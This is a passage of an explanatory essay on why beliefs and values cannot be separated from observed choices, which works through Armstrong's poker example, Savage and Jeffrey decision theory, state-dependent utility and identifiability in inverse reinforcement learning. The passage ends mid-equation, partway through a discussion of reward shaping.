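# Inferring Preferences from Choices Made with Hidden Information: Why Beliefs and Values Are Hard to Separate

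## How one poker call can have opposite explanations

People work out what others want by watching what they do. Economists do this with purchases and bets, and computer scientists have written algorithms that estimate a person's goals from her actions. The inference gets harder when the person is uncertain, because her choice then depends on both what she wants and how likely she thinks each result is. A belief here is the probability that an agent (a person or program that makes choices) assigns to a state of the world or the result of an action. An agent's values, or preferences, are how much it wants each outcome. An observer can't see either directly, and different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice.

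Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a small example of the problem, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em, a form of poker where each player holds two private cards and everyone shares five face-up cards, called the board. In the last round of betting, Alice has four tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two specific cards that would give him a straight flush (five consecutive cards of one suit). He has played the hand very confidently and has just raised. Alice doesn't have enough money to raise again, so she can either call or fold. If she calls, she matches his bet and they go to the showdown, where both players turn over their cards. If she folds, she gives up the pot.

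Armstrong considers two beliefs Alice might have. She may think Bob is very unlikely to hold those two cards, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he does. Armstrong also considers two aims. The obvious one is to win money, but Alice may prefer to take Bob home. If she thinks winning at poker will put him in a receptive mood, she wants to lose as much as she can on this hand.

| | Alice wants to win money | Alice wants to lose, to please Bob |
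|---|---|---|
| She thinks Bob does not have the straight flush | Call | Fold |
| She thinks Bob has it | Fold | Call |

Armstrong gives no stakes, but adding some makes the table easier to check. Suppose the pot holds 150 and a call costs 50. Let p be the probability Alice assigns to winning the showdown. Calling gains her 150 with probability p and loses her 50 with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of 200p − 50, while folding gains her nothing. If Alice wants money, she calls when that average is above zero, which happens when p is above 25%. If she wants to lose, she calls when p is below 25%. She would then rather call and lose than fold, because a losing call gives Bob her 50 on top of the pot, and she would rather fold than call and win.

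The average is an expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the definition doesn't require it to rise with money, so the Alice who wants to lose is maximising expected utility as competently as the Alice who wants to win.

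Now Alice calls. An observer who accepts the table can rule out two of the four pairs of belief and aim. Either Alice wants money and expects to win, or she wants to lose and expects the straight flush to beat her. Both beliefs and both aims are still possible, but if the observer learned either her belief or her aim, he could infer the other.

### Who cannot see what

Bob's cards are private information, meaning that he knows them and Alice does not. In game theory, an information set is the group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when she chooses. Alice holds two cards and five are on the board, so Bob's two cards come from the remaining 45. They could be any of 990 pairs, so her information set contains 990 situations, and she is winning in 989 of them. Her policy, the rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation (called a strategy in games), must give the same action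 for the whole set, so she cannot call in those 989 and fold in the other one.

Unlike Alice, the observer does not know what she believes or wants, and seeing Bob's cards would not tell him. Suppose she calls, Bob shows a worse hand, and she wins the pot. She may have wanted to win money and judged Bob's hand correctly, or wanted to lose and misjudged it. Television viewers who can see every card know more than Alice does about the state of the game, but they still cannot tell why she called.

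A card player might reasonably object that one chance in 990 is too small to cause serious fear. For Alice's chance of winning to drop from 989 in 990 to under 25%, Bob's betting would have to be about 3,000 times as likely with the straight flush as with his other possible hands on average. A player's confidence is rarely such strong evidence. At these stakes, the fearful Alice is either reading a great deal into Bob's manner or miscalculating. The example still works if Alice has a middling hand, which makes either belief reasonable and leaves the table unchanged. But people usually settle such cases the way the objection does, by ruling out a belief because no sensible person would hold it and then inferring the aim from the action.

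### What a call does to the odds

An observer who already has opinions about Alice can express them as probabilities and update them with Bayes' rule. He assigns a probability to each of the four pairs of belief and aim (his prior), removes the pairs that her action rules out, and scales up the rest until they add to 100%. Suppose first that he thinks each belief and each aim equally likely, and the two independent. Each pair then starts at 25%, and after a call the two remaining pairs are at 50% each. The probability that Alice wants money is still 50%, and so is the probability that she is confident, so he has learned nothing about her aim or her belief separately.

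Now let him start out 90% sure that Alice plays for money and 70% sure that she is confident of winning, again independently.

| Aim and belief | Before | After a call | After a fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money, confident | 63% | 95.5% | 0 |
| Wants money, fears the straight flush | 27% | 0 | 79.4% |
| Wants to lose, confident | 7% | 0 | 20.6% |
| Wants to lose, fears the straight flush | 3% | 4.5% | 0 |

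A call raises the money motive from 90% to about 95%, and a fold lowers it to about 79%. It looks as if Alice's behaviour is at last giving something away about what she wants. The arithmetic in odds shows where the movement comes from. Before the call, the odds on the money motive were 9 to 1. The call multiplies them by 7/3, giving 21 to 1, and 7 to 3 is simply the observer's own prior odds that Alice is confident. Had he been 70% sure that she feared the straight flush, the very same call would have *lowered* the money motive from 90% to 79%. So the strength of the evidence about her aim, and even its direction, depends on what he already thought about her belief. The prior does this work. (The independence is a guess too: an Alice who is smitten with Bob may also overrate his cards.)

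Armstrong makes the point more generally in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, which concerns machines that learn what people want. He agrees that an AI can start deducing preferences from actions if it is given a joint prior over people's reward functions (numerical scores for what they want) and their policies. But he worries about how to write that prior down. The claim that people are biased and understand their own wishes imperfectly is true but much too vague to calculate with.

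Real players also make slips, which the table does not account for. The usual way to allow for slips is noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, writes the rule with a sensitivity number α. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. With slips allowed, a call no longer rules out any pair completely, and it still does not separate the explanations. Take a money-seeking Alice who gives herself a 35% chance of winning, and an Alice who wants to lose and gives herself a 15% chance. For each of them, a call is worth 20 more than a fold. If α is 0.05, both call about 73% of the time, and their rates would match at any other α.

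Noisy rationality is a common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) object that people's errors are systematic as well as random, so an observer who treats a repeated mistake as noise will misjudge what the person wants.

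### Whether more evidence would settle it

Whether watching more hands could reveal the right explanation is what econometricians call a question of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many uses, defines a quantity as identified if the model and unlimited data of a given kind would together determine it uniquely. This question comes before estimation, because if two values of a quantity imply the same data, no sample, however large, can distinguish them. The textbook example is supply and demand. In 1915 Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out as demand shifted.

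Suppose Alice faces the same situation ten thousand times and calls in 70% of the hands. She might want money and be confident 70% of the time, or want to lose and be confident 30% of the time. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and another ten thousand hands would only make the 70% more exact. An observer could distinguish them if he knew how often she is confident. If he knew it was 70% of the time, each call would favor the money motive by 7 to 3, and five calls in a row would raise the odds that she wants money throughout from 9 to 1 to more than 600 to 1. But he cannot learn how often she is confident from the calls.

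Economists have long faced this problem. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) writes that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers therefore commonly assume expectations of a particular sort. The poker observer's 70% is the same kind of assumption.

Observing varied actions helps more than observing the same action repeatedly. Armstrong grants that if Alice could raise as well as call or fold, her three actions might make it easier to tell the four pairs of beliefs and preferences apart. But he replies that the example limited the pairs as artificially as it limited the actions. Once Alice can raise, she needs a view of how Bob would react, and she might raise to win more from a weaker hand, to make Bob fold a stronger one, or to lose more to the straight flush. She could also have other motives, such as wanting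 some mixture of Bob and money, or wanting money but disliking risk.

The same problem arises when Alice has ordinary aims but dislikes risk. Suppose the 50 is the last of her money and her utility is the square root of what she ends up with. She ends up with 50 if she folds, 200 if she calls and wins, and nothing if she calls and loses. The square root of 50 is half the square root of 200, so she calls only when her chance of winning exceeds 50%. If she folds, she may well think she has a 40% chance, but an observer who takes her utility to be money itself will conclude that she put it below 25%.

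Her behaviour on other hands may help less than one would hope. If Alice mainly wants money, she might still take Bob as a consolation prize. She might also have played hard for money all evening because she mainly wants Bob and thinks he will enjoy beating a worthy opponent more. She also has reasons to mislead anyone who asks her.

Armstrong concludes only that it is "not clear" that a richer version of the problem would be easier, and his argument supports no more than that. Whether it would be easier depends on whether the range of actions grows faster than the range of explanations that the observer is prepared to consider. Helzner's simulations suggest that the difficulty is serious even with rather few explanations. His model fixes the ranking of outcomes in advance, which excludes an Alice who wants to lose. It leaves open only what the agent believes and how far apart the outcomes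 are in utility. Even so, a change in beliefs can largely cancel a change in utilities, because the choices depend on both only through expected utility. With realistic numbers of choices, and under Helzner's priors and design, the simulated data gave a sharp estimate of α but barely separated beliefs from utilities.

Critics continued to argue that more data would settle the question, and in a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes much of this. Anyone who saw how Alice answers Bob's flirting, what she confesses to her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing Bob's cards would expect to know which Alice she was. But he argues that people can do this only because they already share a narrow, detailed model of other people. For instance, they largely agree on when someone is angry and that drunkenness impairs judgement. Without that shared model, one can describe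 an Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly as the money-seeking Alice does. She would not seem human, but the observed behaviour would not rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

This possibility is much stranger than the one in the original poker hand, where both versions of Alice reason well. Suppose that Alice glimpses Bob's cards, sees that she is winning, and folds. An observer who still believes she wants money must suppose that she knowingly chose the worse option by her own standards. Most people would understandably refuse to suppose this. Armstrong argues that their refusal is an assumption about Alice, however sound, and that a machine would need some source for it.

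Armstrong is fairly hopeful that it could, and describes the problem of learning people's values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In the post, he plans to extract the assumptions that people already use to interpret one another. One reader objected that those assumptions are no easier to extract than the values themselves. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either task was insoluble. He pointed to *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, where he looks for Alice's aim in the procedure she uses to decide.

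## What decision theory proves about reading beliefs and values from choices

Alice's observer sees only what she does in one kind of hand. Decision theorists have asked what an observer could infer from a much better record, in which an agent never makes a mistake and the observer can find out which of any two bets she prefers. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a way to recover both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from such preferences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that these preferences determine exactly one probability function if they obey six axioms and a prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. This second condition is an assumption about her values that her preferences cannot confirm.

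### Measuring belief with bets

Ramsey starts with an event that the agent does not care about in itself and thinks is as likely to happen as not, such as a coin landing heads. The observer can identify such an event because the agent is indifferent between a bet that gives a good prize on heads and a poor one on tails, and a bet with the prizes swapped. If she thought heads was more likely, she would prefer the first bet.

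The observer can then use the coin to measure her utilities. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 100. If she is indifferent between a certain $40 and a toss for $100 or nothing, $40 has a utility of 50. If she is indifferent between a certain $15 and a toss for $40 or nothing, $15 has a utility of 25. The observer can now measure her beliefs about other events. Suppose she is indifferent between $15 and a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. Her probability of rain times 100 must equal 25, so she puts the chance of rain at 25%.

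Savage measures belief first. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and the agent ranks all possible acts. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, the theory takes her to think rain is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the two axioms this step needs. She must rank outcomes the same way in every state, and the size of the prize must not change which event she prefers to bet on. The remaining axioms require her to rank all acts consistently, to ignore states where the acts she is comparing have the same outcome, and to prefer at least one act to another. They also require that the states divide finely enough to turn her comparisons of likelihood into numbers. Her ranking then fixes her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

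With data like these, the observer could easily find Alice's aim by asking whether she would rather win 150 or lose 50 whatever Bob holds, since the two Alices would answer differently. But Savage needs a ranking of every assignment of outcomes to states, including some that nobody can choose and so nobody can be observed choosing. The encyclopedia's example is an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

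### When a prize is worth more in one state

Even this ideal record does not fully separate beliefs from values. The best-known example is in the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987 as an appendix to a chapter by the economist Jacques Drèze. Aumann, also an economist, describes a Mr. Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) works through a version in which Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. Mrs. Smith wants his honest opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result.

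Suppose Smith thinks she has an 80% chance of living and would value money equally whether she lived or died. Or suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance, but a dollar would be worth four times as much to him if she lived, because he would have someone to spend it with.

| | Thinks 80%, values money equally | Thinks 50%, values money four times as much if she lives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 if she lives | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
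| $30 if she dies | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |

Both Smiths take the $10 bet on survival. The figures in the right-hand column are 2.5 times those on the left, as they would be for any other bet, because both Smiths weight a dollar four times as heavily if she lives as if she dies. An observer can infer this 4-to-1 weighting from Smith's bets but cannot tell how much of it comes from his beliefs rather than his values.

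Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general argument in one line. Let p(s) be the probability of a state s and u(x) the utility of a prize x. For any other probabilities q(s), as long as none is zero,

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x).

So an observer can replace p with q and multiply the utility in each state by p(s)/q(s), and every act keeps its expected utility. Changing Smith's 80% to 50% means multiplying the utilities by 1.6 in that state and 0.4 in the other, a ratio of 4 to 1. Any q fits the same choices, provided it gives some chance to every state that p does.

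Some kinds of state-dependent value lead to choices that violate Savage's axioms. In one of Baccelli's variations, Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, but he would become cautious with money if she died, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him instead of x. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. With $100 at stake, the bet on the 10% event is worth 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 5. With $9 at stake, the values are 0.9 and 1.5. His preference between the bets therefore depends on the size of the prize, which violates one of the axioms, so an observer can tell that something is wrong. If he would instead take up a life of prayer after her death and come to dislike money, his choices would violate another axiom. But if her death would reduce the value of every prize by the same proportion,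 his choices would satisfy all the axioms.

In extreme cases, the observer can be badly wrong without any warning. Baccelli imagines an election expert who believes a candidate will win, and who would be so miserable if he did that no payment would matter to her. So she is indifferent among all bets that pay only if he wins. Savage interprets such indifference as certainty that the event won't happen, and would conclude that she is sure the candidate will lose.

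Ramsey's coin has the same problem. Baccelli points out that an event with a probability of one third also passes the test for an even chance if prizes are worth twice as much when it happens. The observer therefore has to know already that the agent doesn't care how the coin lands. Baccelli also retells an example from Mark Schervish and colleagues that shows how reasonable the mistake can seem. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if an event happens and two dollars if it does not. An observer who takes bets in dollars and assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent either way may find that the agent gives the event a probability of one half. If the observer took the same person's bets in euros and assumed the same about euros, the result would be one third.

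Watching Smith respond to new evidence does not separate the two explanations. Suppose a test result arrives that is three times as likely if the operation will succeed. If Smith had put the chance of success at 80%, his odds rise to 12 to 1. If he had put it at 50%, his odds rise only to 3 to 1, but he values money four times as much if the operation succeeds, so his choices again weight success over failure by 12 to 1. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, proves that this always happens in Savage's framework. Even if a person updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, his choices before and after the evidence fit infinitely many priors.

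The difference matters to anyone who wants to act for Smith with better information. Suppose hospital records show that her true chance of survival is 50%. A helper who accepted the first explanation would correct Smith's optimism and move his money to the $30 bet on her death, which now has an expected value of 15, compared with 5 for his current bet. A helper who accepted the second would leave his bet unchanged.

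Savage replied to Aumann that the difficulties were serious but he was prepared to accept them until something better came along. His remedy was to describe outcomes more fully. If the outcome is "$100 and my wife alive" rather than "$100", its value no longer depends on how the operation goes. But his theory then requires acts that deliver this outcome even when the operation kills her, which Savage was willing to contemplate. The remedy also works only if the observer knows which details to include, which means already knowing a good deal about what Smith values.

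### What extra data would separate them

Drèze proposed in 1961 to study agents who can influence the events they bet on. Suppose Smith will operate on his wife himself and can use either of two techniques. He thinks one gives her a 50% chance of survival and the other 75%. An observer who wants to reinterpret his choices multiplies the probability of survival by m and the probability of death by n, and adjusts the values to compensate. The new probabilities must still sum to 1. With only the 50% technique, this requires 0.5m + 0.5n = 1, which many pairs satisfy, including m = 1.6 and n = 0.4, which turn 50% into 80%. The other technique adds the requirement that 0.75m + 0.25n = 1. The same pair fails this requirement because it gives 1.3. Only m = n = 1 satisfies both equations, and it leaves Smith's probabilities unchanged.

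Baccelli proves the general version: the probabilities are unique if the agent can bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions over the states as there are states. The observer needs to know Smith's preferences among bets that Smith can help to win, but doesn't need to see which technique Smith uses. The observer must also assume that every technique takes Smith the same effort, and that the value of an outcome does not depend on which bet produced it. In a separate paper, Baccelli argues that influence over events does not solve the problem without special assumptions like these.

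Drèze thought influence was also necessary, but Baccelli disagrees. Some models replace expected utility with a more cautious rule, under which the agent considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by the one that is worst for it. Different bets then involve different probabilities, much as Smith's techniques do, and the same algebra can make the set unique. But a set inferred this way may mix what the agent believes with how much she dislikes uncertainty. Baccelli finds no way to separate beliefs from values using choices alone when the agent maximises expected utility and cannot affect events.

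Karni's proposal combines influence with new information. In his framework, the agent chooses an action and a bet together, as someone might start a diet and buy health insurance. The observer must know her preferences among these pairs before and after she receives a signal, such as a medical test result, and how likely each signal is in each condition. Karni proves that if the signals and actions are varied enough, and a signal changes her beliefs without changing her values, only one set of probabilities fits her preferences.

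Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, instead relied on hypothetical preferences. An interviewer might ask Smith which bet he would want if his wife's chance were exactly 50%. Since the question supplies the probability, his answer reflects only his values. The Smith who values money equally either way would take the $30 on her death, and the other would still take the $10 on her survival. But Smith never faces this choice, so the observer has to take his word for it. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some similar way.

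In economics, Grant and Karni study an employer who designs an incentive contract using probabilities and utilities that fit the worker's choices but are not the worker's own. The contract can lead the worker to choose an action that is bad for the employer.

### Probability and desirability on the same propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory that needs no impossible acts. It drops the distinction between states, which people have beliefs about, and outcomes, which they want. Probability and desirability (Jeffrey's word for utility) both attach to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Acts are propositions too, ones that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition holds. If A and B cannot both be true,

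V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the Bolker-Jeffrey theory and recommends it to economists. The theory assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so no outcome has a value independent of belief. For example, how much someone wants to swim always depends partly on what she believes, because the swim might bring on a cramp and the cramp might lead to drowning. The theory also lets propositions keep the probabilities they actually have, whereas Savage's theory may require an agent to imagine that tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss.

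The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which preferences the theory can represent. The agent must rank propositions completely and continuously, and must place "A or B" somewhere between A and B. Her preferences must also pass a test for equal likelihood. Suppose she is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, A and B, and likes a third, C, better or worse. She thinks A and B equally probable if she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", and the result must be the same for every such C.

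Bolker also proved how much these preferences leave open. Starting from any probability P and desirability V that fit, an observer can form another pair that fits exactly as well:

P′ = P(cV + d), V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the ranking of propositions the same. Second, cV + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is certainly true, so that probabilities still add up to 1. Third, cV + d must be positive for every proposition in the ranking, so that none gets a negative probability.

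Take a proposition and its negation, each with probability 0.5, with desirabilities of +1 and −1. The certain proposition has a desirability of zero. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 gives these results:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition true | 0.5 | +1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Proposition false | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The new average is 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2, which is still zero. The original agent thought the two possibilities equally likely, while the new one thinks the good possibility three times as likely as the bad one and minds the bad one more than the original agent did. The two agents still rank every proposition the same way. They would also agree after learning the same new fact, because the ranking already includes their preferences given that fact.

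This gap is narrower than the one in Savage's theory, where an observer could rescale each state separately. Here, only c is free once he has fixed the zero and unit of desirability, and he can't give it just any value. The example works only if no proposition has a desirability of −2 or less.

Because of that restriction, the probabilities are unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any positive c would then make cV + d negative for some bad enough proposition, and any negative c would do so for some good enough one, so c must be 0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But Broome notes that nobody has given a clear account of what makes preferences unbounded in this sense, and an observer with a finite record could hardly check whether they are.

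A direct comparison of likelihoods also works. In the table, learning that the agent thinks the proposition as likely as its negation forces c to zero. The philosopher James Joyce adds conditions on such comparisons to Jeffrey's axioms, and *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* derives a unique probability from two separate rankings, one of preference and one of confidence. These extra data are about belief itself, so the observer has to get them some way other than watching choices. The encyclopedia describes an alternative from the philosopher Richard Bradley, who lets the agent also have preferences about "if … then" statements.

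### Whether the two are separate at all

Most of these writers treat the gap as a limit on measurement. In their view, Smith has a definite belief that his bets fail to show. Abram Demski (2018), in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, suggests that beliefs may be less definite than that. Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, credits the idea to his colleague Scott Garrabrant and to a 2009 observation by Vladimir Nesov. He draws each event as an arrow on a graph. The arrow's horizontal coordinate is the event's probability P, and its vertical coordinate is Q = P × V, where V is the event's desirability, so the arrow's slope is V. When two events exclude each other, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The preferred event is the one whose arrow points further anticlockwise. Rotating the whole graph preserves these preferences but changes the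 horizontal coordinates, and so the probabilities.

His example is a traveller choosing between two paths. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller considers the two worlds equally likely whichever way he goes, so he goes left because more is at stake in Left World. After a rotation of 30 degrees, he still goes left, but for strange reasons. He now thinks the probability that he is in Left World is about 25% if he goes left and 69% if he goes right, as if his choice were evidence about the map. Larger differences in value within Left World compensate for this change in his beliefs.

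Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". On this view, it is natural to see a probability as partly a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens in a given world. He admits that the framework awkwardly requires the agent to have a preference between any two events, including events she cannot affect.

One reader could not see how a choice of path could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world, and suspected that the metaphor did not suit decisions. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird but said that it followed from the axioms. Savage's axioms rule it out, which Demski considered "cheating". Another reader asked why anyone should call P a probability if it is just the denominator of a ratio chosen to reproduce a ranking. A third preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derives the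 laws of probability from requirements on consistent belief before introducing utility, which seemed a sensible way to keep probability and utility separate.

A more sympathetic reader compared the rotation to how traders price derivatives. Traders use "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give bad outcomes extra weight so that they don't have to adjust for investors' dislike of risk separately. The reader thought the post was meant only to build intuition, and Demski largely agreed. He added that an agent can have an expected value for every event without an underlying utility function for whole worlds.

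Jaynes's objection seems right as far as it goes. Bolker's theorem concerns what preferences determine, and it would show that belief has no separate existence only if nothing else could determine a belief. Evidence, memory and what a person says about the odds might also determine one.

### Interpreting with charity

Philosophers of language encountered a similar problem. Donald Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter" who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, desires or language. By 1980 he was using Jeffrey's theory, with sentences in place of propositions, so that the interpreter could begin from which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true. David Lewis, in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what Karl believes and wants. Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does.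 He later stressed that this is not enough, because one can distort beliefs and desires that fit Karl's actions in ways that cancel out, and the perverse result fits just as well.

Davidson and Lewis both add a principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Applied crudely, this assumption goes wrong when information is hidden, because an interpreter who could see Bob's cards would credit Alice with a true belief about them even though she can't see them. Lewis's version suits such cases better. His interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs that Karl's evidence supports and the sorts of desires that would be reasonable after a life like his.

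Charity about belief resolves the case of Mr. Smith if the interpreter knows what Smith knows. Hospital records show a 50% success rate, so the interpreter assumes that Smith believes the chance is 50% and infers that money is worth four times as much to him if his wife lives. But Smith may be an optimist who has talked himself into 80%. The interpreter would then mistake his error for a value, and a helper who relied on that interpretation would preserve bets that Smith would want to change if he saw the records clearly.

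Charity about belief, the assumption that Alice believes what her evidence supports, doesn't reveal what she wants if she holds a middling hand instead of four tens. Her cards and Bob's manner could then reasonably support a chance of winning above or below the 25% she needs to call if she wants the money. An interpreter therefore can't rule out either that she wants the pot or that she wants Bob to have it.

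He can still apply the principle of charity to Alice's desires. People who play poker usually want to win, so he would assume she wants money and infer from her call that she thinks her chances are good. That is probably the best guess about a stranger, but it is the same assumption as the 90% prior in the earlier calculation, and his conclusions about both her aim and her belief now depend on it. Lewis would also have the interpreter consider the life she has led, and if she has spent an evening flirting with Bob, wanting to lose to him may be reasonable too.

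## What a complete record of behaviour leaves undetermined

Decision theorists learn about an agent from her preferences among bets, including bets that nobody could offer. Computer scientists and econometricians usually have only a log of what someone did in a series of situations. An observer with a complete log would know how often the agent would take each action in every situation she could face. He still couldn't work out what she wants, even if she always chose the best action given her beliefs and preferences, because different rewards paired with different beliefs fit the log equally well. If she may also make mistakes of any kind, every possible reward fits the log.

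### Choices over time

The standard model of such a log is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which gives her a reward r(s, a) and moves her to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). She tries to maximise her total discounted reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor β between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, but economists had been estimating much the same model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields.

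Economists and machine learning researchers both have to explain why a person in the same state does not always do the same thing. Economists suppose that she notices something the observer can't see, which makes some actions more attractive at that moment. Machine learning researchers usually suppose that she gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts predict identical behaviour, and both reduce to noisy rationality, if the hidden influences follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel) and the bonus has a matching size. So even with a complete log, an observer can't tell whether her apparent randomness comes from private information or from a taste for variety.

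Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if the agent keeps returning to every state, an observer with a long enough log can learn her policy by counting how often she takes each action there. But the policy gives him far fewer quantities than he wants to infer. For |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust count |S|(|A| − 1) choice probabilities and 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns.

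With two states and two actions, there are 11 unknowns: one discount factor, two rewards (the formula takes one action's reward in each state as given) and eight transition probabilities. The policy supplies only two equations, one for the probability of the first action in each state. A stricter count would still leave nine unknowns. It would drop four transition probabilities, since the probabilities of moving to either state add up to 1, and add the two missing rewards.

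### Trading belief against reward

The count doesn't show which beliefs go with which rewards. For that, the observer needs the equation for the value of an action, which adds the reward the agent gets now to the value she expects afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Here V(s′) is the value to her of being in state s′ and continuing to choose as she does, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A rational agent takes the action with the highest Q, and a noisily rational one takes actions with a higher Q more often. In both cases her behaviour depends on r and p only through Q.

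The probabilities p in this equation are her beliefs, since she has nothing else to plan with. Now replace them with any other beliefs q, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ V(s′) [p(s′|s, a) − q(s′|s, a)].

The value of the action becomes r′ + β Σ qV. The two terms containing q cancel, which leaves r + β Σ pV, the original Q. V depends only on the Q values, so it is also unchanged, and the replacement works in every state at once. An agent with beliefs q and reward r′ therefore behaves exactly like the first agent for every q, however absurd.

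In Alice's poker hand, calling wins 150 chips or loses 50, and folding is worth nothing. The hand ends at once, so there is no discounting. Suppose one player is 90% sure of winning and cares only about chips, while another is 10% sure and also enjoys calling, perhaps because she hates being bluffed. The formula gives the enjoyment she needs for calling to be worth as much to her as to the first player, which is 0.8 × 150 + 0.8 × 50 = 160 chips.

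| | Confident player | Gloomy player who likes to call |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she gives herself of winning | 90% | 10% |
| Chips she expects from a call | +130 | −30 |
| Pleasure of calling, in chips | 0 | 160 |
| Total value of a call | 130 | 130 |
| Value of a fold | 0 | 0 |

The two players call equally often at any level of noise. Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation had the same structure, except that in his case the value of money offset the difference in belief.

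The gloomy player's reward attaches to the action, since she likes calling regardless of the outcome. Assuming that people care only about outcomes would rule her out, but an observer still couldn't separate beliefs from values in a single hand. A player who is 10% sure of winning, values a win at −650 and values a loss at about +217 also expects 130 from a call. She has the same preferences as the Alice who wants to lose, scaled up so that she calls as often as the confident player.

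The restriction starts to help when the observer sees other hands. If this second Alice holds cards that nobody can beat, and knows it, she expects −650 from a call and folds, while the money-seeker calls. The observer can't remove this difference by supposing that she values winning differently in that hand, because the restriction requires the same outcome to have the same value in every hand. If rewards could depend on actions, she could have a separate taste for calling in each hand, of whatever size her supposed beliefs required.

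Cao and colleagues use a counting argument to show that many policies have no corresponding reward that depends on the state alone. Such a reward has only |S| unknown values, which must satisfy about |A| × |S| equations. Assuming the agent knows the true transition probabilities, they also work out when a state-only reward that does exist is unique up to an added constant. In a world without chance, the condition is that all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from some earlier state, or if a chain of such choices connects them.

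The restriction may be false. Many people like gambling for its own sake or keep promises even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. An observer who rules out such motives in advance will attribute their effects to the person's beliefs or to the value the person places on some outcome.

### Rewards that agree today and disagree tomorrow

Even an observer who knows the agent's beliefs can't recover her reward from her policy. Suppose a woman turns left out of her door every morning, walks to a café and then goes home. The right-hand road leads to a park, which she doesn't care about. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a café visit worth 10, turning left is worth 9 to her and turning right is worth nothing. She would behave the same way if she didn't care about the café and got a reward of 9 from turning left.

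This is an example of reward shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′|s, a) Φ(s′).

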